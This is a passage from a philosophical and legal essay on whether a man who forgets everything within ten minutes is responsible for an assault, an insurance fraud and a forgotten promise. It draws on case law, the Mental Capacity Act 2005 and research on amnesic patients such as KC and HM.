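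The point has limited practical importance for human beings, because they take years to become responsive to reasons and keep the ability while they sleep. The ten-minute man learned what hurts people long before his injury. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own, which depends partly on the agent's history. On Marques's explanation, the agent must have certain beliefs about how her agency affects the world, and in that sense take responsibility for how she acts. The man formed such beliefs as a child and still has them.

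History matters again when an act comes straight from a trait. Suppose the man hits people so automatically that he wouldn't stop for any reason at the time. Fischer and Ravizza could still hold him responsible if he had guidance control over how he formed or kept the trait. He may meet that condition if he became violent before the injury and did nothing about it. If he has become violent since, it's harder to blame him for not changing, because he may forget within ten minutes that he has a problem.

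Memory also affects which reasons the ten-minute man can recognise. If he promised his neighbour last week to overlook the next insult, he has a reason to walk away, but he can't respond to it unless someone reminds him of the promise. Griffith (2019), in *Narrative Capacity and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the ability to understand and tell stories helps make people sensitive to reasons and enables them to become full-fledged responsible agents. The ten-minute man can follow a story, but he has lost most of the recent episodes of his own, so he misses the reasons that depend on them. The main reason not to hit his neighbour is that it will hurt, and that reason doesn't depend on any earlier episode.

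### What he must be aware of

Even a modest view usually requires the agent to know roughly what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that a blameworthy agent plausibly has to be aware of: the act, its moral significance, its consequences and its alternatives. Philosophers disagree about the details, and some deny that awareness is necessary at all.

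Philosophers also disagree about whether the agent must have the relevant beliefs consciously in mind. If so, he must hold all of them in a few seconds of working memory, and an angry man may well not be thinking "this is wrong" as he throws a punch. But then anyone could avoid blame by not thinking about morality, which is a good reason to count beliefs that the agent holds without attending to them. On this second view, the memory he needs is mostly long-term semantic memory. The ten-minute man has believed for most of his life that hitting people is wrong, and he still believes it while he is hitting someone.

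The fraud raises a different problem, because the man's only evidence that he invented the burglary is his own note. He might argue that he isn't to blame, because he doesn't remember inventing it and notebooks can be wrong. The encyclopedia discusses an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is famous for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't strictly know that it is arsenic. But he believes that it is, he happens to be right, and he seems no less to blame. Likewise, if the ten-minute man reads that the burglary is an invention, believes it and posts the form, it hardly matters whether his evidence amounts to knowledge.

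### One scheme or thirty decisions

The demanding view gives conflicting results when applied to the fraud as a whole. The fraud is the most carefully planned thing the man has done, which on Bratman's first point can make him more culpable for each step. But he can't keep the plan in his head, and on Bratman's second point a general inability to plan can partly exempt him. How culpable he is depends on whether a plan in a notebook counts as his.

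Gerrans and Kennett describe a patient, R.B., who could recall studying with his friends but felt as if someone else had described the scene to him. The ten-minute man may feel the same way when he reads in his notebook what he has apparently decided to do. Marques thinks that a person owns a plan only if she simulates her future in some way when choosing a course of action, and that without this ownership she lacks guidance control. But the man isn't following the notebook mechanically, since he reads the plan, understands that it is a fraud and takes the next step because he wants the money.

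An employee might take over a desk and find her predecessor's notes for cheating customers. She didn't devise the scheme, and it may feel foreign to her, but if she continues it, she is to blame for what she does from then on. The ten-minute man is at least as much to blame for each form he posts. In one respect he looks worse than an ordinary fraudster, because he decides again every time he sits down, whereas an ordinary fraudster may decide once and then stop thinking about it. Whether he is also responsible on the thirtieth day for the form he posted on the first day is a question about continuity over time, which the modest view of acting doesn't answer.

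### Intent and premeditation

Criminal law is closer to the modest view. California's Penal Code, for example, requires a "union, or joint operation of act and intent". If a woman decides at breakfast to run over her enemy, changes her mind, and then hits him by accident at noon, she hasn't murdered him. But having formed the intention to kill only a second before acting on it is no defense.

In many American states, premeditation separates first-degree murder from less serious kinds, but courts disagree about how much planning it requires beyond an intention to kill. In *Commonwealth v. Carroll* (1963), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the first-degree conviction of a man who had shot his wife after a quarrel, and repeated an old saying that "no time is too short for a wicked man" to plan a murder. If a moment is enough, premeditation is hard to distinguish from intention.

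In *State v. Guthrie* (1995), a restaurant dishwasher had stabbed a co-worker who was teasing him and flicking him with a wet towel. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, partly because the jury instructions had equated premeditation with an intention to kill. The court required evidence that the defendant had considered and weighed the decision, which takes at least some time between forming the intention and acting on it.

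Arizona's statute said that prosecutors did not have to prove actual reflection, but in *State v. Thompson* (2003) the Arizona Supreme Court read it as requiring that the defendant had actually reflected. Prosecutors could prove this from the circumstances. The time available for reflection could be evidence that the defendant had reflected, but it could not replace the reflection itself. California's jury instructions are similar.

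Suppose the ten-minute man had fatally stabbed the person who insulted him. Under the Pennsylvania approach, five seconds might be enough for first-degree murder. In West Virginia, his lawyer would have a good argument that he had reacted without weighing the decision, and it would be just as good if his memory were perfect. The test is whether he reflected, and a man who can remember ten minutes can reflect a fair amount. If he had thought about the killing for an hour and written down his decision, he would have forgotten much of his reasoning by the time he acted. But the courts require reflection before the killing, and it isn't obvious why he would also have to remember it.

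### Deciding with a short memory

English law deals with brief memory explicitly, although in a different setting. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs when people in England and Wales can make their own decisions about matters such as medical treatment and money. Under section 3(1), a person is unable to make a decision if he can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. But under section 3(3), being able to retain the information "for a short period only" does not prevent someone from being regarded as able to decide.

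The two provisions are consistent if the person has to keep the information for as long as it takes to use it, so the necessary time depends on the decision. The man with the ten-minute memory can probably decide whether to have a tooth out, because a dentist can explain the options in three minutes. He would find it harder to choose between two pension schemes if he had forgotten the first by the time he understood the second.

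The relevant information also includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, or of not deciding, so a person has to think about the future to some extent. But section 3 doesn't require him to imagine himself living in it, as Gerrans and Kennett would want. He could understand that an extraction will leave a gap in his teeth as just a fact about his mouth.

The Act is a useful comparison because Parliament considered people who forget quickly and decided that forgetting a decision afterwards doesn't undo it. It would be odd to accept the man's consent to losing a tooth, given when he understood what he was doing, and then deny that he could decide to hit someone in the same three minutes. The Act is not a test of criminal guilt, though, and a court wouldn't acquit him of fraud because he couldn't choose a pension.

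### Automatism and blackouts

A driver who has a seizure and swerves into a cyclist hasn't decided to do anything and doesn't control her arms. This is automatism, the defence that failed for lack of evidence in *Bratty*. A drinker in an alcohol blackout, by contrast, may talk, argue, drive home and pick a fight, keeping track of what is happening from minute to minute, while his brain fails to store lasting memories of any of it. The next day, both may tell the police that they remember nothing.

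Only the driver's answer points to a defence, and what excuses her is her lack of control, not her lack of memory. If she remembered the whole seizure and the drinker remembered the fight, she would be just as innocent and he just as guilty. Glannon makes the general point in *Legal Issues Involving Memory* (2019) that amnesia after an act doesn't show that the person lacked control when he acted, and is not in itself an excuse.

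Guilt depends on what the person intended, knew and controlled at the time of the act, so failing to form a memory of the act doesn't remove the intention behind it. A court needs evidence other than the missing memory to tell the two conditions apart. If witnesses saw the defendant answer questions, step round a table to reach his victim and hide the bottle afterwards, he was probably in control.

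Some cases fall in between. Sleepwalking and other dissociative states can impair a person's ability to form and carry out an intention. Glannon argues that because dissociation comes in degrees, some people in these states keep enough control to be partly responsible. Very drunk people can also be too confused to form the intention that a particular crime requires. English judges have held that a drunken intent is still an intent, but a jury may conclude that the defendant had none. Here too, the excuse would be his confusion during the act. If he chose to get drunk, the law often holds him responsible for less serious crimes anyway.

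The ten-minute man is rather like a drinker in a permanent blackout, except that he is sober. If anything, the comparison understates his responsibility, because alcohol impairs a drinker's judgment as well as his memory, and nothing had impaired the man's judgment when he hit his neighbour.

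## What people with severe amnesia can still do

Gerrans and Kennett think that losing the capacity for mental time travel compromises a person's agency, and Levy suspects that it impairs their understanding of what a person is. Patients with severe amnesia can provide evidence for or against both claims. The philosopher Carl Craver tests such claims by looking for a person who has no episodic memory but still has the capacity said to require it. If he finds one, episodic memory isn't necessary for that capacity.

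If one patient with amnesia can do something, that can be enough to show that the ability doesn't require the lost memory, which is useful because the condition is so rare. Failing a test is much weaker evidence that an ability does require it, since the cause might be damage elsewhere in the brain, or the patient may have forgotten the instructions. Even a success is open to dispute, because a patient can sound competent without being so. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) raise this worry themselves in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, pointing out that people blind from birth use visual metaphors well.

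### KC, HM and DB

The main patient is KC, who was about thirty when he had a motorcycle accident in 1981. It damaged several regions of his brain, including the hippocampus on both sides, which episodic memory depends on. Afterwards he couldn't remember a single event from any part of his life, but he still knew many facts about himself from before the accident, such as that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. The 2014 paper was the last about KC to appear in his lifetime, according to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014).

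KC's character, unlike the ten-minute man's, changed after his injury. He had been a roadie for rock bands, and he drank and took risks. Afterwards he was calm, quiet and content. When researchers asked him to describe himself, he described his new character. He couldn't remember how he had behaved since the injury, so he must have learned this without recalling events. This matters for attributability because it suggests that someone can keep up with changes in his own character while forgetting everything he does.

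HM, the patient mentioned earlier who could rehearse a three-digit number, lost much of both medial temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. In hospital he couldn't remember the staff who attended to him several times a day, or learn the way to his bathroom. The researcher Suzanne Corkin nevertheless described him as courteous, with high moral standards in his personal conduct. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, quote her description but add that nobody thoroughly examined how he made decisions involving values. DB, whose amnesia is less severe than KC's, can answer questions about how time works and talk sensibly about the future in general.

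### A man with a two-second memory

All three patients could hold a conversation. Franz Breundl, a patient known as B, is supposed to have had a far shorter memory. He was a 24-year-old iron foundry worker when escaping gas apparently overcame him. Doctors at a clinic in Würzburg diagnosed severe amnesia from carbon monoxide poisoning, and two of them, Ernst Grünthal and Gustav Störring, published their first report on him in 1930. Störring concluded that B could keep nothing in consciousness for more than two seconds. If so, B would have forgotten an insult before finishing a five-second attack on the person who insulted him.

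German academics argued for nearly three decades about whether the case was genuine. One question was whether B's symptoms were caused by brain damage or were "hysterical", the term at the time for symptoms with a psychological origin. Zangwill (1967), in *The Grünthal-Störring Case of Amnesic Syndrome*, suggested a mixture, in which B had a real memory defect that his mind elaborated on while he was still confused from the gas.

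Tyndel (1967), in *The Grunthal-Storring Case of Amnesic Syndrome*, a letter responding to Zangwill, went further, writing that B reminded him of patients he had seen who were claiming disability pensions or involved in criminal investigations. He also wondered whether B, who had been under a lot of stress before the accident, had needed an escape, though he admitted that this was speculation.

*Remembering Mr B* (Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum, 2014) introduced modern readers to a translation of Störring's account and a film of the patient. Graham had already tentatively suggested, in his earlier *Remembering Mr. B* (2011), that B's main problem was in the "central executive", the part of working memory that directs attention. If so, B is a poor example of what happens when someone loses only long-term memory.

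The case is too uncertain to support any conclusion about responsibility. Graham knew of no other like it, so there is almost no human evidence about an agent that forgets within two seconds. All the experiments below involved people who could keep a question in mind long enough to answer it. They are relevant to an agent that forgets within minutes, but they don't show that anyone could act responsibly without working memory.

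### Knowing that there is a past

Someone who can't remember any past event might not understand what the past is. If so, he could hardly understand that he did something wrong yesterday. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl defended a view like this in 1999. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To have a concept of time, a person has to understand that particular events happened and are now over.
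2. Retaining facts isn't enough for this, because people can know a fact without any idea of the event from which they learned it.
3. Memories of particular events that the person once witnessed do provide this understanding, and nothing else does.
4. So someone who has no such memories has no concept of time.

Many amnesic patients seem to understand time. Hoerl could explain this by pointing out that most of them still remember some events from before their illness. KC is an important test of that explanation because he remembered no such events.

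Craver and his colleagues asked KC about time. KC told them that nobody can change the past, but that people can change the future "by doing different things". He explained that an event in the future won't always be in the future, because "time moves on". When they asked whether a murderer could undo the murder, he said no. He also arranged events from his own life on a timeline covering about twenty years, and put ten out of fifteen in the right order. Four of the other five were events he didn't know about, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. He placed events too close together and too near the present, perhaps because he consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

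Philosophers distinguish between ordering events as earlier or later than one another, which never changes, and ordering them as past, present or future, which changes as time passes. Craver and colleagues conclude that KC understood both. This is strong evidence against the fourth step of Hoerl's argument, unless KC used the words without understanding them. That is hard to believe given his answer about murder, in which he applied the idea that the past is fixed to an example he was unlikely to have rehearsed.

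Hoerl could instead make a weaker claim, that people need episodic memory to acquire a concept of time but not to keep it. KC had three decades of ordinary memory before his accident, so his case can't refute this. People with developmental amnesia, whose memory has been poor since early childhood, provide a better test. One of them, HC, has taken part in some of the same experiments as KC. Her choices between earlier and later rewards were like those of other people her age. But her amnesia is less severe than KC's, so she may have had enough episodic memory to acquire the concept.

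The weaker claim wouldn't help the ten-minute man avoid blame, because he learned as a child what the past is and doesn't need to learn it again. The claim would matter more for an agent that had never had episodic memory.

### Waiting for a larger reward

KC's answers to a questionnaire about attitudes to time suggest that he cared about his future as well as understanding that he had one. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and for being oriented towards the future. He scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure, and only slightly higher for fatalism about the present.

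Since people don't always live up to what they say on questionnaires, the choices he made are more informative. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in five years, and psychologists call this loss of value over time delay discounting. A common formula for it is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *V* is what the reward is worth to the person now, *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 0.1 per year, $2,000 in ten years is worth $1,000 today. If *k* is 1, it is worth only about $182.

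In experiments by Donna Kwan and others, KC chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The larger rewards were $100 or $2,000, with delays of up to ten years, and about eighteen people of his age served as controls. If he lived only in the present, he should have been much more impatient than they were. If time meant nothing to him, he should always have picked the larger sum. He did neither. He was willing to wait if the later reward was big enough, and his discounting was well within the normal range. Three less severe patients, DG, DA and HC, also chose much as their controls did. (DA is the gregarious man who had to leave his profession.)

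With only one man and eighteen controls, finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. The $2,000 was also hypothetical, and it's easy to say you would wait for money you won't receive. But the controls faced the same hypothetical choices, and a man with no concern for his future would have had little reason to answer as they did.

Research on dementia seems to conflict with this. *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, reports that in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, worse episodic memory and future thinking are associated with steeper discounting of future rewards. This is most likely because these conditions affect more than episodic memory. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, also makes people more impatient. KC's injuries extended to this area. His ordinary patience is therefore more surprising, and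 it shows how hard it is to predict one person's choices from a brain scan.

KC's patience matters for the fraud because the ten-minute man has to compare money from the insurer with the risk of prison a year or more later. If he is like KC, he can give prison about as much weight as anyone else does, even if he can't imagine himself there.

Imagining the future does help most people to be patient. In one experiment, healthy people became more willing to wait for money after picturing themselves spending it, for example at a theatre in two months. Patients with hippocampal damage did not, probably because they couldn't form the picture. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about using this technique to treat people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, who may struggle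 to imagine future events. The ten-minute man may therefore start with normal self-control but lack one way of strengthening it when he is tempted.

Imagining the future seems to make people more patient than remembering the past does. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) had people with no memory disorder recall events from their lives before choosing between rewards. In the first of three experiments, this made them more patient on one standard measure but not on another. In the second, it had no significant effect compared with counting. So being unable to remember last year may not, by itself, make the man much less patient.

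### Regret

Shoemaker treats regret as one of the emotions most typical of answerability, so it matters whether someone without episodic memory can feel it. KC could explain what regret was. He said that a person might regret losing a lot of money, and that someone who felt regret would try to put things right and would be angry with himself. But he couldn't think of anything he regretted, and he didn't think his mother or Richard Nixon had any regrets.

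Craver and colleagues found some indirect evidence that regret influenced his choices. They used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which people's preferences tend to be inconsistent. In the textbook version, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance of $5 million. But the second pair is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by the usual rules of decision theory the preference shouldn't change.

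One explanation for the inconsistency is that people expect to regret it bitterly if they turn down a certain million and end up with nothing. KC was as prone to the inconsistency as the controls were. But people may simply find certainty attractive, in which case the result doesn't involve regret. The interview is more direct evidence, and it suggests that KC knew what regret was but couldn't think of anything to regret. Somebody would have had to tell him what he had done. We can't tell from the interview whether he would have felt regret then, because nobody confronted him with something he had done wrong.

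### A blank tomorrow

When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked KC what he would be doing the next day, KC thought for fifteen seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared trying to think about the future to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up.

Other patients with hippocampal damage also give sparse accounts of their futures, although some researchers dispute how general the problem is. The problem may have little to do with time, since many of these patients also do badly when asked to imagine an undated, made-up scene such as a busy market. In their review, McCormick and colleagues favour the explanation that the hippocampus helps people construct mental scenes, whether past, future or fictitious. If they are right, the ten-minute man is more like someone with a poor visual imagination than someone who doesn't realise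 that tomorrow will come. This weakens Gerrans and Kennett's case a little, since nobody thinks that a poor visual imagination excuses fraud. But they could reply that a person who can't picture an outcome also can't sample how it would feel, and KC's normal discounting doesn't rule that out.

The loss can also affect practical planning. TT, a London taxi driver, lost much of the function of his hippocampus after encephalitis. Researchers had him drive through a virtual version of central London. He did well when he could stay on the main roads. When a journey required smaller streets, he got confused, took long detours and sometimes never arrived, even though he had learned those streets long before his illness. The reviewers suggest that he couldn't picture in advance where he had to turn.

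The ten-minute man's fraud might go wrong in a similar way. Posting the next form is like driving on a main road, because the notebook tells him what to do. If the adjuster rings with a question that the notebook doesn't cover, he has to combine what he told her in three earlier letters with what a real burglar would have done, and he may well give himself away. Being incompetent at fraud in some circumstances doesn't make him innocent of it.

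Craver and colleagues mention that patients also have profound deficits in retelling narratives, even ones that people know as general knowledge rather than from their own lives. For Griffith, who links responsibility to the ability to understand and tell stories, this is more worrying than losing some personal memories. But someone can follow a story and react sensibly to it without being able to retell it well, and people mostly need to follow what is going on while they act.

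### Learning from earlier choices

In the Iowa gambling task, a player draws cards one at a time from several decks. Some decks bring large wins but even larger losses, so they lose money over time. The others bring smaller wins and losses but are better in the long run. Nobody tells the player which is which. Healthy people soon start to prefer the good decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad one.

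Patients with hippocampal damage didn't develop a preference for any deck. They couldn't combine the results of many draws, as the task required. Forgetting the last card during a pause doesn't explain this, because they did equally badly whether they had to wait six seconds between cards or could draw again at once. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also did badly, but because they kept choosing the decks with large wins.

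This is consistent with KC's sensible choices about money, because the two tasks make different demands. When KC decided between $100 now and $2,000 later, the question contained everything he needed to know. In the gambling task, the reasons for choosing a deck depend on earlier results, which the patients had forgotten. In one study, their skin still reacted both before they drew a card and when they saw the result, and these reactions were stronger than normal. Their bodies were registering something about the wins and losses that their choices didn't reflect.

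The same thing could happen with harm that builds up over several occasions. Suppose the ten-minute man's teasing upsets his sister a little more each time he visits. He may notice on each visit that she is unhappy, but not that it's getting worse. A written record might help, as the notebook does with the fraud, if he or somebody else thought to write down how she reacted.

Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, think that standard tests underestimate this problem. They describe a dinner party at which a host has to keep track of who arrived on time, who knows whom and what each guest likes to drink. A host who can't combine these details falls back on general rules, such as pouring wine for everybody. It would be unkind to blame an amnesic host for giving wine to a guest who had said an hour earlier that she didn't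 drink. He knows that he shouldn't press alcohol on people who don't want it, but he has forgotten what she said, so he can't tell that the rule applies to her.

Rubin and colleagues report that amnesic patients do badly at connecting items, such as a face and the scene behind it, even over delays as short as those of working memory. In some tasks they had trouble even when all the information was still in front of them. The ten-minute man's memory window therefore overstates what a real patient can do, since a real patient may miss a connection between two things that happened seconds apart.

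### Refusing to do harm

The experiment most relevant to the blow is about harming people. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after encephalitis with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Each man read fifty short scenarios and said whether he would do what the scenario proposed.

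Some scenarios had no moral content, such as a choice between two paths for harvesting turnips. In the "impersonal" ones, the moral question was less emotional, for example whether to keep the cash from a rich man's lost wallet. Others involved doing something terrible for a selfish reason, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. In most of the hardest ones, the choice was whether to kill one person to save others. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a man who is already dying. The table gives the average percentage of scenarios in which the men said yes.

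| Type of scenario | Number of scenarios | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral question | 18 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 11 | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, with little conflict | 8 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, with serious conflict | 13 | 33.8% | 65.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The patients were about half as willing as the controls to do serious harm for a greater good. They also sweated more throughout the task, and afterwards they said they had refused because of a gut feeling against hurting anyone. The controls felt this aversion too, but then considered how many people they could save. The controls also tended to picture the hard scenarios vividly, while most of the patients didn't.

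McCormick and colleagues suggest that healthy people overcome their first horror by imagining the lives they would save, and that the patients couldn't do this. Simple forgetting may also have contributed. During the task, many controls worked out general rules, for example that killing was acceptable if the victim was about to die anyway. Remembering earlier scenarios helps people build such rules, but the patients judged each scenario separately.

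Another study, by Craver and others in 2016, didn't find this reluctance to do harm. Its patients had damage beyond the hippocampus, and they judged what was morally acceptable rather than saying what they would do. Either difference could explain the result, or it could be due to chance because the groups were so small.

The patients' refusals don't show a defect in their moral understanding, since plenty of thoughtful people would also refuse to shoot the dying sailor. The patients rejected every harmful action in the scenarios that most resemble ordinary wrongdoing. In another experiment, people judged someone's character before and after learning that the person had done something wrong, and patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinion even more than healthy people did. These reactions strongly suggest that the patients understand that punching somebody is wrong.

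The experiment is limited evidence about the ten-minute man. Its five patients had much milder memory loss than KC, since they still produced about two thirds as many episodic details about their lives as healthy people did. They were also sitting calmly at a computer, and a man who wouldn't leave a stranger bleeding in a hypothetical case might still hit a neighbour who had just insulted him. Nobody tested whether the patients could stop themselves when angry or answer for something they had really done. The study is about moral judgment, which responsibility requires, and it doesn't show whether they met the other conditions.

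Shoemaker holds that accountability requires empathy. KC and similar patients can work out what other people are thinking, but one study found reduced empathy after hippocampal damage, possibly because the patients couldn't vividly imagine another person's situation. This might slightly reduce the ten-minute man's accountability for harm he would have to imagine, such as the insurer's other customers paying more. It would excuse the blow less, since he can see his neighbour's face.

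There is also some evidence that unpleasant emotions last longer in these patients than in other people. The ten-minute man may still be angry half an hour after the insult without knowing why. If he then snaps at his sister, anyone who takes this as contempt for her would be wrong, and he couldn't correct them.

### Depending on other people

McCormick and her colleagues also asked a close relative of each of the five patients to rate his personality before and after the illness on seven-point scales. On average, the ratings rose most for how easily the patients felt overwhelmed (2.4 points) and how much they depended on others (2.0 points). Relatives also reported that the patients had less stamina and initiative and were more socially withdrawn. The researchers point out that a patient may seem to lack initiative simply because he can't remember what he meant to start. All five patients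 knew they had a memory problem.

The amount of help patients need varies widely. *The effects of hippocampal lesions on MRI measures* describes two men with amnesia after carbon monoxide poisoning. One is a 39-year-old artist who has had severe amnesia for twenty years. He completed a film studies course after his injury, looks after his young son, and manages his daily tasks with effort and a complex system of reminders. The other, a 66-year-old former insurance salesman, doesn't know the date or where he is. The artist has kept most of his memories of his own life and the salesman hasn't, which may partly explain the difference.

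The artist's case shows that someone with a poor memory can hold a long-term responsibility, such as caring for a child. What such a person can take on depends partly on their reminders. If the artist's reminders failed, he would be the same man with the same brain, but he could no longer meet all his commitments.

Almost everything scientists know about severe amnesia depends on patients agreeing to take part in research. In *Consent without memory* (2018), Craver and Rosenbaum ask whether someone with episodic amnesia can consent to an experiment. If KC understood the past and the future and could weigh a later benefit against an earlier one, he could probably understand a simple study well enough to agree to it. The Mental Capacity Act similarly allows people who retain information only briefly to make decisions. The five men in the moral judgment experiment gave written consent, and the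 researchers also involved close relatives.

Forgetting causes more trouble after someone consents to a study than during the consent itself. Volunteers can normally leave whenever they like, but the man whose memory lasts ten minutes might be halfway through an afternoon of tests with no idea that he had volunteered. He could still object if he was bored or upset, but to decide whether to continue, he would need someone to tell him that he had agreed to take part and was free to stop.

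## Responsibility for harm caused by forgetting

A volunteer who forgets that he agreed to take part in a study usually harms nobody, but other lapses of memory cause harm, including deaths. *Responsibility for Forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) reports that since 1998 an average of 37 children a year have died of heatstroke because their parents forgot them in hot cars. Often the parent is hurrying to work and has departed from a routine, for example by taking the child to daycare when the other parent normally would.

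The ten-minute man's missed call is a much smaller failure of the same kind. He forgot the blow only afterwards, but he missed the call because he forgot. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, explains why it is puzzling to blame anyone for forgetting. On the standard view, people are to blame for something only if they had control over it and were aware of what they were doing. A parent who drives to work, having forgotten the baby asleep in the back, seems to meet neither condition. He didn't choose to forget, and if he had been aware of the baby, he would have stopped. So he seems not to be to blame, although many people would blame him, and he would probably blame himself.

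### Four ways to blame a forgetter

One reply is that people have more control over forgetting than they think. In a typical experiment on directed forgetting, two groups learn a list of words. The experimenter then tells one group to forget the list and the other to keep remembering it. Both groups learn a second list and try to recall everything. The group told to forget recalls less of the first list. An instruction to forget also affects memories of people's own lives. In a 2005 experiment that Bernecker cites, it led people to recall about 24 percent fewer events from the previous week. In a 2007 experiment with a list of words, the difference was 11 percent.

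These results would matter if someone had tried to forget an unwelcome promise. They are little help with the parent, who was not trying to forget, and Bernecker accepts that most forgetting is unintentional. Someone who can forget on purpose may still be unable to stop himself from forgetting by accident. The ten-minute man can forget on purpose far more easily than the volunteers could. If he regrets his promise, he only has to write nothing down and think about something else for ten minutes. But then he would be using his amnesia to break the promise deliberately.

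Another reply is tracing. On this view, someone is to blame for a present failure because of an earlier choice that led to it. A very drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he could have decided not to drink. Bernecker compares a man who forgets his partner's birthday for the first time with one who has often forgotten it and still sets no reminder. The second man seems more to blame, which tracing explains by his earlier failure to set a reminder.

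Tracing is harder to apply to Bernecker's example of Jill, a single mother whose babysitter cancels just as she is leaving to fetch her son from school. She takes the baby along and leaves her asleep in the car. It is very hot, but the pick-up has never taken more than a few minutes. At the school, Jill gets caught up for hours in a dispute about her son's punishment and forgets the baby, whom she later finds unconscious. Bernecker points out that if we blame Jill for leaving the baby in the car or for not setting an alarm, we are blaming her for relying on her memory, not for forgetting. Tracing can justify blaming her for forgetting only if she had good reason to distrust her memory, and she had none if it had never failed her over anything important.

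We may not need to blame Jill for forgetting as well, since leaving a baby in a hot car is bad enough. The philosopher Holly Smith (not the Smith who defends answerability) thinks people are to blame only for the earlier choice that led them to forget. *In Defense of Moderation* quotes her argument that a culpably ignorant person still fails to meet one of the conditions for being to blame for what he does in ignorance. If she is right, two people who carelessly set no alarm are equally to blame, even if one happens to remember in time.

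A third approach loosens the awareness condition, so that someone is to blame if a rational person in his situation would have been aware of what he was doing. Bernecker agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that unintentional forgetting is "just unfortunate", and he rejects the idea that a rational person, who gives up a belief or an intention only for a good reason, would never forget anything. But if rational people sometimes forget, it's hard to say how much they would remember or how thoroughly they would search their memories. Bernecker thinks this is a good reason to drop the approach. That seems hasty, because courts routinely apply the standard of a reasonable person without being able to define it precisely.

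Amnesia causes a worse problem because we must decide how much of the man's condition to count as part of his situation. If the rational person has the same injury, she will have forgotten the call too. If she has an ordinary memory, he will fall short of her every day through no fault of his own. It would be fairer to compare him with someone who knows she has the injury and would therefore have written the promise down at four o'clock. But this blames him for not writing it down then, so the account relies on tracing again.

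Attributionism, the last of the four, denies that blame requires either control or awareness. On this view, a lapse is blameworthy if it expresses the person's attitude to others. A man who forgets his partner's birthday, and sees no need to apologise when he finds out, probably doesn't care much about her feelings. The philosopher George Sher describes a case like Jill's, in which a woman called Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car. Sher blames her partly because the lapse comes from her character. If she had been less concerned about her children, or less anxious about conflict, she would have remembered the dog. Bernecker objects that Alessandra may love her dog and have been a model owner until that day, in which case we would have to invent a flaw in her to justify blaming her.

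Levy also thinks that we can learn nothing about someone's will from a single lapse, though we might from a clear pattern. Sifferd, in *Unconscious Mens Rea*, disagrees about single lapses. If Tim forgets to take out the trash, his partner Rob may let it go. If Tim forgets to come to Rob's biopsy for possible cancer, Rob is very likely to hold him responsible, even if Tim has never done anything like it before. This is plausible for people with ordinary memories, who rarely forget what matters most to them. It doesn't apply to the ten-minute man, who forgets important things as quickly as trivial ones, so even a hundred missed calls would not by themselves show that he didn't care about his sister.

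### Forgetting in criminal law

Criminal law has a related difficulty in classifying forgetting as recklessness or negligence. A reckless person, unlike a merely negligent one, is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Someone who forgets did know about the risk, and in one sense may still know. The parent might have realised at once if a colleague at work had asked where the baby was. The philosopher of law Douglas Husak subtitled his 2011 article on negligence and belief *The Special Case of Forgetting*. If stored beliefs count as awareness, some forgetters might be reckless. But recklessness normally involves deciding to run a risk, and the parent made no such decision.

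Drunkenness raises a similar problem. Husak (2021), in *Intoxicants and Culpability*, writes that it's hard to think of many issues on which Anglo-American jurisdictions differ more. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a defendant counts as reckless if he got himself drunk and so missed a risk he would have noticed sober. This is close to tracing in statutory form. The rule doesn't apply if somebody secretly put vodka in his soda water. Amnesia from a brain injury is more like the spiked drink, since the man didn't choose it. Leaving his diary at home can be a choice, but the rule covers only intoxication.

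In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, Hurd and Moore (2011) list the usual explanations of why negligence might deserve punishment. The person may have failed to use his capacity to notice the risk, a defect of character may have kept him from noticing it, or he may be at fault for having that defect. At five o'clock the ten-minute man is unable to remember the call, and his injury isn't a defect of character. A review on the legal website Jotwell makes a broader argument against punishing negligence, that people forget and overlook risks all the time, so doing so shows no moral defect. According to Trofimov, critics of punishing negligence still accept that people should be liable for it in civil law. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me?* that even where negligence is a crime, the law often requires it to be "gross".

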